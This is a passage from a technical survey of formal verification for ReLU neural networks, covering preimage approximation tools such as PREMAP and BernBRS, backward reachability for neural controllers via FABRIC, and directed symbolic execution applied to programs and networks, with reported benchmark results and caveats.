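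Clip-and-Verify can apply the constraint in two ways. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box and re-evaluates the stored linear bounds on the smaller box. "Complete clipping" keeps the original box and, like INVPROP, gives the constraint a multiplier. Unlike INVPROP, it applies the constraint directly to the inputs, without going back through the later layers for each neuron. With one constraint and a box, finding the best multiplier takes only a sort and a few sums. In the example, both versions give the same bound as INVPROP, z1 ≥ −0.5. In general, complete clipping is tighter because it uses the exact region allowed by a slanted constraint, while relaxed clipping uses the smallest box around that region.

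When there are several constraints, complete clipping adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared this with the Gurobi solver, which they limited to ten iterations of its linear-programming algorithm. The average errors in the bounds were similar, but clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds.

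## When is the set of inputs itself the answer?

The methods so far compute sets of inputs to reach a verdict, but for some questions the set itself is the answer. A user may want to know what share of the inputs satisfies a property that fails for some of them, or which starting states will lead a controlled system to its target. The image is not enough to answer either question. In the running example, the outputs fill [0, 2], which shows that some inputs give an output of at least 1.5, but not how many or which ones.

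Since computing an exact preimage is #P-hard, most tools for larger networks compute an under-approximation, an over-approximation or both.

### Measuring a preimage

Let the target in the running example be y ≥ 1.5, on the same square as before. An input reaches the target if x1 ≥ 0.75 or x1 + |x2| ≥ 1.5. The first condition gives a strip of width 0.25 and height 2, with area 0.5. The second adds two triangles next to the strip, one at the top edge of the square and one at the bottom, each with area 0.03125. The preimage therefore has area 0.5625, or 14.1% of the square's area of 4.

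Linear bounds can enclose this share without listing the activation patterns. Setting λ = 1 in the lower line λz of both neurons gives y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which certifies the strip x1 ≥ 0.75, or 12.5% of the square. Back-substitution gives the upper bound y ≤ x1 + 2, so only inputs with x1 ≥ −0.5, or 75% of the square, can reach the target.

The bound that is best for reaching a verdict is not always best for finding a set of inputs. To get the highest guaranteed minimum of y, a verifier would set λ = 0 for both neurons, because this gives y ≥ 0, while the bound y ≥ 2·x1 falls to −2 at the left edge. But y ≥ 0 does not show that any input produces an output of at least 1.5.

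### How PREMAP works

PREMAP, by Zhang and colleagues, automates this calculation and refines the result. It extends the method from Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, which concentrated on under-approximations. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each inequality that defines the target, add an output neuron whose value is at least 0 exactly when the inequality holds.
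2. Use back-substitution to find a linear lower bound on each added neuron over the current part of the input region. The inputs for which all these bounds are at least 0 form a polytope inside the preimage. Upper bounds instead give a polytope that contains the preimage.
3. Adjust the slopes of the lower lines to make the inner polytope as large as possible, or the outer one as small as possible.
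4. Split the part with the largest estimated gap between its polytope and the true preimage, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on both pieces.

PREMAP stops when the polytopes reach a chosen total volume or when it reaches its split limit. The parts don't overlap, so the volumes of their polytopes can be added. The result is still sound if the user stops early.

Step 2 is forward abstraction by the threshold test, because the bounds y ≥ 2·x1 and y ≤ x1 + 2 are the same for every threshold. The target affects how PREMAP converts the bounds into constraints on the input, how it adjusts the slopes and where it splits. Clip-and-Verify converts bounds into input constraints in the same way, but uses them to reach a verdict.

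Exact polytope volumes take a lot of computation, so PREMAP estimates them by sampling inputs and counting how many fall inside. Gradient ascent cannot use a plain count, because a small change in slope usually leaves the count unchanged. PREMAP therefore gives each sample a smooth score based on how far inside or outside the polytope it lies. Sampling errors can lead to poor choices of slopes and splits, but they cannot make a polytope unsound, since the linear bounds hold for every permitted slope.

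PREMAP can split either an input range or an unstable neuron. To split an input range, it tries halving the range of each input in turn and keeps the split with the best score. To split on a neuron, it chooses the one that divides the part most evenly and treats the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately, which removes that neuron's relaxation.

The table shows both kinds of split in the running example, with the slopes that certify the largest area.

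| Split | Share certain to reach the target | Share that might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 75% |
| x1 at 0 | 12.5% | 43.8% |
| Neuron a2 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| Both neurons | 14.1% | 14.1% |

Splitting x1 rules out the left half and narrows the triangles in the right half, which tightens only the over-approximation. Splitting on a2 also adds one of the two missing triangles to the under-approximation. Splitting on both neurons makes both sets exact but uses all four activation patterns.

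### What PREMAP achieved

Zhang and colleagues measured precision by the coverage ratio, the volume of the approximation divided by that of the true preimage. A ratio of 1 is perfect. Apart from sampling error, the ratio is below 1 for an under-approximation and above 1 for an over-approximation.

The smallest tests used networks that an exact method by Matoba and Fleuret (2020) could also analyse. One network selects one of four parking spaces given a two-coordinate position, and has one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The other test, VCAS, uses nine networks that advise pilots on avoiding vertical collisions, each with one hidden layer of 21 neurons. PREMAP stopped at a coverage of 0.90 for under-approximations and 1.10 for over-approximations.

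| Task | Method | Under-approximation | Time | Over-approximation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | INVPROP | 0.909 | 2.4 s | 1.059 | 0.8 s |
| Parking | PREMAP | 0.945 | 1.1 s | 1.081 | 1.1 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 0.908 | 10.8 s | 1.041 | 1.0 s |

The exact method took an average of 3,175 seconds for parking and 6,363 seconds for VCAS. It needed 13 polytopes for parking and 131 for VCAS, while PREMAP's under-approximations used 4 and 15. PREMAP was about 2,800 times faster on parking, but the baseline was probably slow for an exact method. The parking network has only two inputs and 20 neurons, whereas SyReNN divided two-dimensional slices of a 300-neuron network in 10 to 13 seconds.

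INVPROP computed a tighter over-approximation for parking than PREMAP, and did so faster. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to INVPROP using the output constraint to tighten the hidden neurons' bounds, which PREMAP does not do.

On three larger controllers, PREMAP did better than a newer version of INVPROP that can also compute under-approximations. Cartpole balances a pole on a cart, Lunarlander lands a spacecraft, and Dubinsrejoin steers an aircraft back to its place beside a lead aircraft. The first two have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the third has two of 256.

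| Controller | Method | Under-approximation | Time | Over-approximation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | INVPROP | 0.760 | 19.8 s | 1.119 | 224.7 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 0.766 | 13.3 s | 1.242 | 5.8 s |
| Lunarlander | INVPROP | 0.756 | 325.2 s | 1.378 | 358.4 s |
| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 0.759 | 8.1 s | 1.247 | 50.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | INVPROP | 0.441 | 360.7 s | 1.876 | 361.2 s |
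| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 0.765 | 12.7 s | 1.232 | 8.8 s |

Zhang and colleagues report that PREMAP was more precise and faster on every controller, but INVPROP's over-approximation for Cartpole was tighter. PREMAP's targets in its other tests on these controllers were 0.75 and 1.25, and its results here lie just past them, so it may have stopped before reaching its best precision. Its time on Cartpole therefore doesn't show how long it would need to match INVPROP's 1.119. The results do show that well-chosen splits can help more than tighter bounds on each part. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

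The running time also depends heavily on the input region. For the largest Dubinsrejoin region tested, PREMAP needed 677 polytopes and 590 seconds to reach a coverage of 0.75.

Splitting on inputs usually worked better than splitting on neurons for these controllers, because one cut through the input region can fix several neurons as active or inactive. In one Dubinsrejoin test, PREMAP needed 2 polytopes with input splits and 226 with neuron splits. But trying a split on every input takes time. On a Lunarlander test, input splits gave 36 polytopes in 35 seconds and neuron splits gave 134 in 14 seconds.

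### Coverage is not robustness

For images, trying a split on every input takes too much memory, so PREMAP splits on neurons instead. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 100 neurons. They looked for the perturbed versions of an image that the network is guaranteed to classify correctly, with a target coverage of 0.75.

Their new version also gives each split a multiplier, much as INVPROP does for output constraints, so the split can improve the bounds on other neurons.

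| Pixel change | Coverage without multipliers | Time | Coverage with multipliers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.752 | 131 s | 0.756 | 29 s |
| 0.08 | 0.751 | 306 s | 0.751 | 218 s |
| 0.09 | 0.165 | 507 s | 0.751 | 366 s |

PREMAP did worse when a small patch of pixels could take any value. It covered the whole region for a 3-by-3-pixel patch at the centre of the image, but only 43% of the region for a 4-by-4 patch, even with multipliers. The multipliers made almost no difference to over-approximations.

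In another test, with a pixel change of 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that covered 100% of the region, up to sampling error. This doesn't prove robustness, because the coverage ratio describes typical perturbations, and the rare misclassified inputs that an attacker looks for could fill a volume far too small for random samples to find. For example, a box half as wide as the region in each of the 784 dimensions fills only about one part in 10²³⁶ of it.

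### Proving what share of inputs is good

A quantitative property states that at least a given share p of the input region reaches the target. PREMAP proves such a property by refining its under-approximation until the volume is at least p of the region. If PREMAP has split every unstable neuron and the volume is still too small, the property is false, because no relaxation error remains. It is therefore complete for ReLU networks when it splits on neurons without a limit on the number of splits.

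In the running example, the strip x1 ≥ 0.75 is enough to prove that at least 10% of the square reaches y ≥ 1.5. Proving a share of 14% requires splitting on both neurons, and the same splits refute a share of 15%.

Both papers note that an over-approximation cannot prove a quantitative property, since it may contain inputs that miss the target. But it can refute one. In the example, the 75% bound rules out any claim that 80% of the square reaches the target. When the target is the set of bad outputs, an over-approximation is also the right tool for showing that at most a certain share of inputs is bad.

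Zhang and colleagues tested three properties with p = 90%. In the VCAS test, for example, the own aircraft was level or climbing, the other was descending, and the correct advice was "no conflict". In 5.6 seconds, PREMAP proved that the network gives this advice on at least 90.8% of the region. The proven share was 90.0% for both the Cartpole property, which took 12.1 seconds, and the Lunarlander property, which took 429 seconds.

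These proofs need reliable volumes as well as sound polytopes. The published algorithm stops when an estimated volume passes the threshold, and a result of 90.0% leaves little room for estimation error. A strict proof would need the exact final volume or a guaranteed lower bound on it. PREMAP also stopped before certifying the other 10% of inputs, so the results don't establish that those inputs are bad.

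### Both sets in one run

PREMAP needs separate runs for its two approximations because it adjusts the slopes differently for each. BernBRS, Albool and Shoukry's tool for networks with polynomial activation functions, computes both approximations together. It encloses each activation function between two parallel lines and uses back-substitution to obtain lower and upper bounds on the output.

BernBRS compares these bounds with the target on each part of the input region. If the bounds prove that every input in the part reaches the target, it adds the part to both the inner and outer sets. If they prove that none does, it discards the part. Otherwise, it narrows the part by backward contraction and splits it if the result is still undecided. When it stops splitting, it adds the inputs that certainly reach the target to the inner set and those that might reach it to the outer set.

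Using parallel lines can reduce precision. In the running example, the lines z/2 and z/2 + 1 around each ReLU give x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2. The upper bound is the same as before, but the lower bound never reaches 1.5 on the square, so the first inner set would be empty.

BernBRS can easily bound the polynomial activation functions because it writes each one as a weighted average of fixed coefficients, with weights that depend on the input. The smallest and largest coefficients therefore always enclose the polynomial's range. For z² on [−1, 1], the coefficients are 1, −1 and 1, which gives the range [−1, 1] instead of the true [0, 1]. On [0, 1], they are 0, 0 and 1, and the range is exact. Splitting the interval thus tightens the range as well as the bounding lines.

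Dividing the range of each of p neurons into a low, a middle and a high interval would normally create 3ᵖ parts. BernBRS avoids this by splitting the second neuron only where the first is in its middle interval, the third only where the first two are both in theirs, and so on. This creates at most 2p + 1 parts, which for ten neurons is 21 instead of 59,049. BernBRS uses sampled inputs to choose the middle intervals, and splits where the expected reduction in the gap between the bounds is largest.

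Albool and Shoukry apply BernBRS to a model of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, together with its controller, and to a polynomial network trained to imitate part of TinyBERT, a small language model. The certified sets hold only for these substitute networks. They use experiments, not proofs, to check how well the robot model, a linearised approximation, matches the simulator and how well the polynomial network matches TinyBERT.

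### From which states will a system reach its target?

A neural network controller and the system it steers can be treated as a single function that maps each state to the state one time step later, as in INVPROP's control tests. The preimage of a target under this function is the set of states that reach the target in one step, and taking the preimage again gives the states that reach it in two. These sets are called backward reachable sets.

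Disturbances such as wind complicate the definition because they can give the same state several possible successors. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that may reach a target under some disturbance from states that must reach it under every disturbance. The two sets support different guarantees.

| Guarantee | Backward set | Approximation | What the proof must show |
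|---|---|---|---|
| The system never becomes unsafe | States that may reach the unsafe set | Over-approximation | No starting state lies in it |
| The system always reaches its goal | States that must reach the goal | Under-approximation | Every starting state lies in it |

Forward analysis needs only one kind of approximation, an over-approximation of the future states, to prove both that a system is safe and that it reaches its goal. The system is safe if this set never contains an unsafe state, and it reaches the goal if the set lies entirely inside the goal at some step.

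Some systems also have a control input that the user can still choose. In *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, Zhang, Winn and colleagues look for states from which at least one sequence of choices reaches the goal. No sequence works from a state outside their over-approximation, and at least one works from any state inside their under-approximation. To compute the under-approximation, they replace the nonlinear part of the dynamics with a linear function, bound the error and shrink the target by that bound. Any state that reaches the smaller target in the linear model also reaches the original target in the real system.

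### Why errors compound

Most methods simplify the set after each step, and the error becomes part of the next step's target. The error can build up quickly, as it does in a system whose next state is (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), like the first layer of the running example.

Let the target be the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. The states that reach it in one step satisfy |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1, which is a diamond with half the square's area. A tool that stores only boxes has to enclose the diamond in the original square, so the next step starts from the same target. The true set halves in area at each step while the box stays the same size, so after ten steps the box's area is 1,024 times too large. An under-approximation instead uses the largest box inside the diamond, which has half the diamond's area, so after ten steps the certified set's area is 1,024 times too small.

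Analysing several steps together reduces the error. Two steps of this system map (x1, x2) to (2·x1, 2·x2), so the exact two-step set is a box, and a tool that treats both steps as one function finds it without error. INVPROP also got its tight result on the double integrator by analysing the whole chain at once. But each extra step adds another copy of the network and the dynamics to the problem.

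Another option is to keep many pieces instead of one box. In the method of Zhang, Winn and colleagues, each step can produce one piece for every combination of a feasible activation pattern, a piece of the approximated dynamics and a piece of the current target. With ten patterns and five pieces of dynamics, one target could become 50 pieces after one step and 125,000 after three. Many of these are empty and can be removed after checking them with a linear program. When computing an under-approximation, the method can also keep only a sample of the pieces, which is sound because dropping a piece only makes the certified set smaller.

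### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC covers the first part of the time horizon with forward analysis and the last part with backward analysis. To prove that the system reaches its goal, it checks that the forward set lies inside an under-approximation of the states that must reach the goal in the remaining steps. To prove safety, it checks that the forward sets avoid the unsafe states and that the last forward set also avoids an over-approximation of the states that may become unsafe later. Each direction covers fewer steps, which limits how much its errors build up.

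A component called DRiPy computes the backward over-approximation. It encloses the nonlinear dynamics in flat-sided pieces and encodes the network as a mixed-integer program. It then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each state variable, which gives a box, and repeats the calculation within this box because a smaller range allows a tighter enclosure. DRiPy extends DRIP, which handled only linear dynamics.

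The under-approximation relies on forward analysis. FABRIC samples states from the backward over-approximation, checks which ones reach the target, and proposes a box among them. It accepts the box only if a forward over-approximation from the whole box lies inside the target, which proves that every state in the box reaches the target.

Akinwande and colleagues tested these components on three systems. TORA is a moving cart with four state variables, Unicycle is a simplified car with four, and Attitude is a rotating aircraft with six. The researchers worked backward five steps and compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool.

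| System | HyBReach-MILP time | DRiPy time | Reduction in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1–1.4 s | 5.2–6.7 s | About 3.5 times |
| Unicycle | 4,740–5,501 s | 125–1,898 s | Over 40 times |
| Attitude | 1,872–2,257 s | 627–1,166 s | Over 2,900 times |

The ranges cover three controller sizes. HyBReach-MILP often reached the 900-second limit per solver call on the two harder systems, which made its boxes looser and slower to compute.

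BURNS found larger under-approximations than FABRIC's methods on TORA, but it returned no set with positive volume on Unicycle and failed for every controller on Attitude. FABRIC's best method succeeded on all of them, but took about 90 minutes for five steps of Attitude.

The most useful test for comparing directions was FABRIC against forward analysis alone, using a forward method that Akinwande and other researchers had developed earlier. FABRIC went back 5 of 20 steps on TORA, 3 of 50 on Unicycle and 2 of 10 on Attitude. These are the times for the largest controllers:

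| System | Forward alone, both properties | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s | 25.6 s |
| Unicycle | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s | 793 s |
| Attitude | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s | 14,841 s |

FABRIC needs a separate run for each of the two properties, while one forward run checks both. On Unicycle, FABRIC was still 3.7 times as fast as the forward-only run for the largest controller and about 2.2 times as fast for the smaller ones. It replaced only the last three forward steps, so those steps presumably took most of the time in the forward-only run.

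Forward analysis alone was faster on TORA for both properties, because the problem was too easy for backward steps to be worthwhile. On Attitude, FABRIC was faster for the safety proof alone but slower for the goal proof, which requires a time-consuming under-approximation. Proving both properties with FABRIC took about twice as long as with forward analysis alone. The user also has to choose in advance how many steps to take in each direction, because FABRIC does not automate this choice.

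## What does directed symbolic execution contribute?

As in network verification, a search for a bug in an ordinary program can work forward from the inputs or backward from the bug. Directed symbolic execution offers several strategies for this search. A ReLU network is equivalent to a simple program, so some of these strategies may also help find bad outputs or rule them out.

### Symbolic execution and path explosion

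Symbolic execution dates from the mid-1970s. It runs a program with symbols in place of actual input values, so a single run can stand for many inputs. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, explain it with a small program equivalent to this one, whose inputs are a and b:

```
x = 1
y = 0
if a ≠ 0:
    y = x + 3
    if b = 0:
        x = 2·(a + b)
assert x ≠ y
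```

The last line is an assertion, a condition that should always hold, and the goal is to find out whether any input makes it fail. At each if statement, the tool uses a constraint solver to find which outcomes are possible. If both are, it follows each one separately. For every path, it records the value of each variable in terms of a and b, and the path condition, which is the set of constraints an input must satisfy for the program to follow that path.

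| Path condition | x | y | Can x equal y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0 | 1 | 4 | No |
| a ≠ 0 and b = 0 | 2·(a + b) | 4 | Yes, if a = 2 |

These three paths cover every input, and the solver finds that the assertion fails for a = 2, b = 0. Random testing would almost never find this input, because two 32-bit integers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations.

Most programs have too many paths to search completely. Each branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths, and a loop can repeat its branches many times. Researchers call this growth path explosion. A tool that runs out of time can still report a genuine failing input, but it cannot prove that none exists, because the paths it has explored only under-approximate the program's behaviour. The order in which it explores paths therefore strongly affects whether it finds a failure in time.

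### Three strategies for reaching a target

General-purpose tools such as KLEE choose paths that cover as much of the code as possible. In *Directed Symbolic Execution*, Ma, Khoo and colleagues (2011) wanted instead to reach one chosen line, which a developer might need to do to check whether a warning from another tool points to a real bug. They proposed two strategies and a mixed one, and added them to Otter, their symbolic executor for C programs.

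Shortest-distance search always continues the path that is the fewest steps from the target in the control-flow graph, a map of which statements can follow which. In one test program, a loop reads command-line arguments and writes to a four-slot array whenever an argument is "b". A fifth "b" overflows the array. Five rounds of the loop allow 93 paths, and only one causes the overflow. Shortest-distance search found that path in 0.4 seconds, while choosing paths at random took 15.3 seconds.

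This strategy can fail because a short route in the control-flow graph may be impossible to follow. In a second test program, a loop counts i from 0 to 999 and calls a function f when the input m equals i. An assertion inside f can fail only if m is 7, and for every other m the function loops forever. Shortest-distance search enters f at the first opportunity, with m = 0, and gets stuck in the infinite loop.

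Call-chain-backward search starts in the function that contains the target and treats that function's arguments as unknown. It runs ordinary forward symbolic execution from the start of the function until it finds a path to the target. Then it moves to each caller of that function, runs forward from the caller's start to the call, and tries to attach the path it already found. It repeats this until it reaches the start of the program.

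In the second test program, this search first finds a path through f that requires m = 7, then only has to find a call with that value. It took 7.3 seconds when it used shortest distance to choose paths inside each function, whereas shortest-distance search alone had not finished after 600 seconds. Ma and colleagues explain that starting closer to the target means exploring shorter paths with fewer branches.

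However, a search that starts in the middle of a program lacks the constraints that earlier code places on the input. In a third test program, the main function calls another function, g, only if m is at least 30. The loop that calls f is now inside g, and the assertion fails only for m = 37. The backward search doesn't have the constraint m ≥ 30 when it analyses g, so it wastes time on smaller values and reaches the time limit.

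The mixed strategy alternates call-chain-backward search with a forward search from the start of the program, giving each about half of the computation. The forward search supplies the condition m ≥ 30. When it reaches a call to f, it can attach the path the backward search already found and skip the branches inside f. With KLEE's strategy as the forward search, the mixed strategy took 148 seconds on the third program, compared with 588 seconds for KLEE's strategy alone.

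### Results on real programs

Ma and colleagues then tested the strategies on known bugs in six programs from GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands. The programs have 2,400 lines of code combined and share a library of about 30,000 lines. Running times varied widely, so the researchers ran each strategy 41 times on every program. The table gives median times in seconds, and the totals count a time-out as 1,800 seconds. "KLEE's strategy" in the table refers to Otter's version of that strategy. The backward search chooses paths at random inside each function.

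| Program | Shortest distance | Call-chain backward | KLEE's strategy | Mixture of KLEE's strategy and backward search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mkdir | 34.7 | 163.0 | 168.9 | 124.7 |
| mkfifo | 13.1 | 70.2 | 41.7 | 38.2 |
| mknod | Time-out | 216.5 | 174.8 | 93.1 |
| paste | 12.6 | 26.0 | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| ptx | 18.4 | 24.2 | 33.2 | 27.1 |
| seq | 12.1 | 30.9 | 354.8 | 49.3 |
| Total | 1,891.0 | 530.9 | 795.8 | 360.9 |

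Shortest-distance search was the fastest on five programs and failed completely on mknod. The main function of mknod calls quote() in several places, and the bug occurs only in a later call. Shortest-distance search takes the first call, because that call is closer to the target, and gets stuck inside quote(). The programs mkdir and mkfifo have a similar structure, but in those programs the first call leads to the bug.

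On mknod, combining backward and forward search was faster than using either alone. The backward search found the failing path inside quote(), and the forward search found a path from the start of the program to the right call to quote().

The overall ranking depends on one program, mknod. On the other five, shortest-distance search took 91 seconds in total and the mixture took 268 seconds. The mixture has the lower overall total as long as the failure on mknod is counted as more than 270 seconds. Shortest-distance search was stuck on mknod, so a longer time limit would probably have widened the gap. Ma and colleagues suggest alternating between the two strategies to combine the speed of shortest-distance search with the reliability of the mixture.

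Mixing does not always help. On paste, the mixture was slower than KLEE's strategy alone. When the forward half used the strategy of SAGE, another symbolic executor, adding the backward search raised the total time from 4,206 to 4,305 seconds. The running times are from 2011, so they are weak evidence about current tools. The failure on mknod, however, would also occur on a faster computer, because it comes from the way shortest-distance search ranks paths.

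### Backward through every statement

Call-chain-backward search moves backward only from a function to its callers, whereas true backward symbolic execution also works backward through the statements inside each function. As Baldoni and colleagues describe it, the tool starts at the target, collects constraints from the branches it meets on the way back, and discards a path once its constraints contradict one another.

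The main difficulty in working backward is that a statement may use a value, such as a memory address, that is set by earlier code the tool has not yet reached. *Multi-Pass Targeted Dynamic Symbolic Execution* (Yavuz, 2024) presents a tool called DESTINA that handles this by combining backward and forward passes. The backward pass uses placeholders for unknown memory. A forward pass over the same statements then replaces the placeholders with actual memory locations wherever it can and checks whether the path is possible.

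DESTINA can also use constraints from impossible paths. In one of the paper's examples, a program reads a number W, runs a loop W times, and then crashes if W = 1000. An ordinary search generates at least 1,000 paths before it reaches the crash. DESTINA first tries a path that skips the loop, which is impossible because it requires both W = 1000 and W ≤ 0. It then keeps W = 1000, the constraint closest to the crash, and runs the program forward with that value, which triggers the crash.

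This guess could be wrong in another program, but then the forward run would just fail to reach the target, so guessing is acceptable when looking for bugs. A proof needs something stronger, such as the bounds in the forward-backward loop, which exclude a value only if no bad run can produce it.

Yavuz compared DESTINA with KLEE in two experiments. The first used 18 small programs, each with a memory error, without the guided forward run. Yavuz reports that KLEE found 17 of the errors and DESTINA found 13, although the paper's table lists only 12 for DESTINA. Loops with many iterations caused some of DESTINA's failures. Yavuz tried several settings for each program and reported the best result, which favours DESTINA.

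The second experiment included the guided forward run and used 11 programs based on OpenSSL, an encryption library. DESTINA explored fewer paths and took less time than KLEE on seven programs. Yavuz reports 4.36 times fewer paths on average and a 2.86-fold speed-up. The path figure matches the average over nine programs, which leaves out one on which both tools ran out of memory and another that KLEE solved in 0.6 seconds while DESTINA reached the 600-second limit. Like shortest-distance search, DESTINA does well on average but occasionally fails completely.

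### A ReLU network as a program

Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, show how to translate a ReLU network into a program with only two kinds of statement. Assignments compute the weighted sums, and if statements apply the ReLUs. The running example becomes:

```
z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
if z1 > 0: a1 = z1, else: a1 = 0
if z2 > 0: a2 = z2, else: a2 = 0
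y = a1 + a2
assert y < 2.5
```

Each path is one activation pattern, under which the network is linear, so its path condition is a set of linear inequalities. For example, the path on which only a1 is active has the conditions x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Adding y ≥ 2.5 to each path condition gives the same cases as the weakest precondition described earlier, although symbolic execution finds them by working forward.

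Such programs are easier to analyse than ordinary ones. They have no loops, and because they also have no pointers, the placeholders that DESTINA needs are unnecessary. They contain no products of unknown values, which are a major obstacle for constraint solvers. Schlüter and Nolte note that a tool can describe all the variables on a path with one matrix and one vector, and update them by matrix multiplication.

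The remaining difficulty is the number of paths, which each unstable neuron can double. A stable neuron adds no paths, because the solver finds that only one side of its if statement is possible.

Both neurons in the running example are unstable, and all four paths are possible on the square. A symbolic executor that checks both sides of every branch needs two solver calls at the first ReLU and four at the second. It then needs one more call per path to check whether the assertion can fail, which makes ten calls in total.

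The bounds from the forward-backward loop leave only the path on which both neurons are active, so one check replaces ten. A bad output on this path requires x1 ≥ 1.25, which contradicts x1 ≤ 1. Computing the bounds took only interval propagation and one subtraction per neuron.

### Following the path of one input

The first symbolic executors for networks avoided path explosion by following a single path. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepCheck, which runs a network on a chosen image and records the activation pattern. On that path, the score of the predicted label is a linear function of the pixels. DeepCheck uses the coefficients to rank the pixels by influence. Ranking them by the coefficient multiplied by the pixel's value worked best.

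DeepCheck then searches for a small change that makes the network misclassify the image. It replaces one or two pixels with symbols, keeps the others fixed, and uses a solver to look for values that keep the activation pattern the same but give a different label the highest score. The ranking determines which pixels it tries first.

The test network had 784 inputs followed by four layers of 10 neurons, and it classified handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. Gopinath and colleagues tested one image of each digit and found that changing a single pixel in each was enough to fool the network. When DeepCheck tried the pixels in order from the top left, it needed 71 to 516 attempts per image to find the first such pixel, or 2,862 in total. With the ranking, it needed 1 to 21 attempts per image, or 84 in total.

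The ranking was even more useful for changing two pixels at once, because an image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels. DeepCheck tried only the 741 pairs among the 39 highest-ranked pixels and found successful attacks on every image. For nine of the ten images, a pair from the top four pixels was enough.

In *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also applied DeepCheck to a network that reads 30 words at a time and classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Replacing the highest-ranked words changed the classification after an average of 6.7 replacements over 11 examples, compared with 14.4 for randomly chosen words. Random choice needed fewer replacements in four of the 11 examples, so the ranking is useful but not reliable.

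The coefficients in this ranking are the gradient of the score, and Gopinath and colleagues point out that other gradient-based rankings would work too. Symbolic execution adds the path condition, which lets a solver look for an exact solution within one activation pattern.

The same restriction limits what DeepCheck can prove. If the solver finds no solution, this proves robustness only to changes in the chosen inputs that preserve the activation pattern. Gopinath and colleagues state the result without this condition.

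In the running example, suppose the property is y < 1.5 and the search starts from the input (0.5, 0.2), where y = 1. On this path y = 2·x1, so a search guided by the ranking tries x1 first. With x2 fixed at 0.2, it finds that any x1 from 0.75 to 1 violates the property. If the search changes only x2, the solver finds no solution because y is 1 everywhere on this path. The search misses the violation at x2 = 1, where y = 1.5, because a2 is inactive there, which puts the input on a different path.

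The later *NeuroSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) translates networks into Java so that Symbolic PathFinder, an existing symbolic executor for Java programs, can analyse them. With one symbolic pixel, the tool took 54 seconds to find a change that made a 10-layer digit classifier label an 8 as a 9.

Running a neural network in a program analyser is slow even before the search begins. A 15-layer image classifier with 890,000 parameters normally labels 100 images in 0.1 seconds, but took 1,908 seconds in the analyser NeuroSPF. Usman and colleagues expect that making all the inputs symbolic would not scale without specialised heuristics.

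### Listing all the paths

A proof has to cover every path that an input in the region can follow. In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues (2022) list all the possible paths and then check each property on them. Their method, dynamic symbolic execution (DSE), normally uses runs on actual inputs to guide the symbolic analysis. In their tests, inputs could produce only about 1% of the activation patterns. For example, two ReLU neurons that compute max(0, w·x) and max(0, −w·x) from the same input x can never both be active.

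The method checks after each layer whether the path so far is possible, and if it is not, can discard every continuation without examining it. The first test network had 19 ReLU neurons and therefore 524,288 patterns. The second had 38 neurons, and Böing and colleagues used it to compare their method with MathSAT and Z3, two general-purpose constraint solvers that analyse the whole network at once.

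| Task | ReLU neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| List every pattern, then check which are possible | 19 | Not finished after 5 days |
| Check after each layer | 19 | 5 hours |
| Check after each layer, in parallel | 19 | 50 minutes |
| Check after each layer, in parallel | 38 | 15 hours |
| Verify one property on the listed paths, in parallel | 38 | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
| Verify the same property with MathSAT | 38 | 43 minutes |
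| Verify the same property with Z3 | 38 | 5.9 days |

Pruning made an impractical calculation feasible, but MathSAT was still much faster for a single property. Böing and colleagues argue that their method is useful when users check several properties, because the list can be reused. If every property took the same time as the one tested, the method would become faster than MathSAT at about 24 properties. The comparison also favours their method because it ran on a server with 72 processors.

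The share of possible patterns must have been far below 1% on the second network, because 1% of 2³⁸ patterns is about 2.7 billion, too many for a solver to check in under six minutes. Possible patterns make up a smaller share as networks grow, which is encouraging for pruning. But their number still rises quickly, and listing them took 18 times as long when the number of neurons doubled.

Schlüter and Nolte arrange the paths in a decision tree, which they call a typed affine decision structure. Each internal node tests a linear inequality on the inputs, and each leaf gives the linear function that the network computes on the path to it, so the tree produces exactly the same outputs as the network. For the running example, the tree would have two levels of tests and four leaves: 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 0. Their own example has two inputs and seven ReLU neurons, which allow 128 patterns,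 but the tree has only 13 leaves once impossible paths are removed.

A complete tree can have 2ⁿ leaves for n neurons. Schlüter and Nolte point out that most networks of interest have at least 100 neurons, often many more, and conclude that exactly describing every region of such networks is currently infeasible. They therefore also define partial trees, in which a tool extends only the paths it needs and records how far through the network each path has reached.

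The speeds reported in all of these results are now mainly of historical interest, because approximate verifiers such as DeepZ could already handle far larger networks in 2018.

### How far the analogy holds

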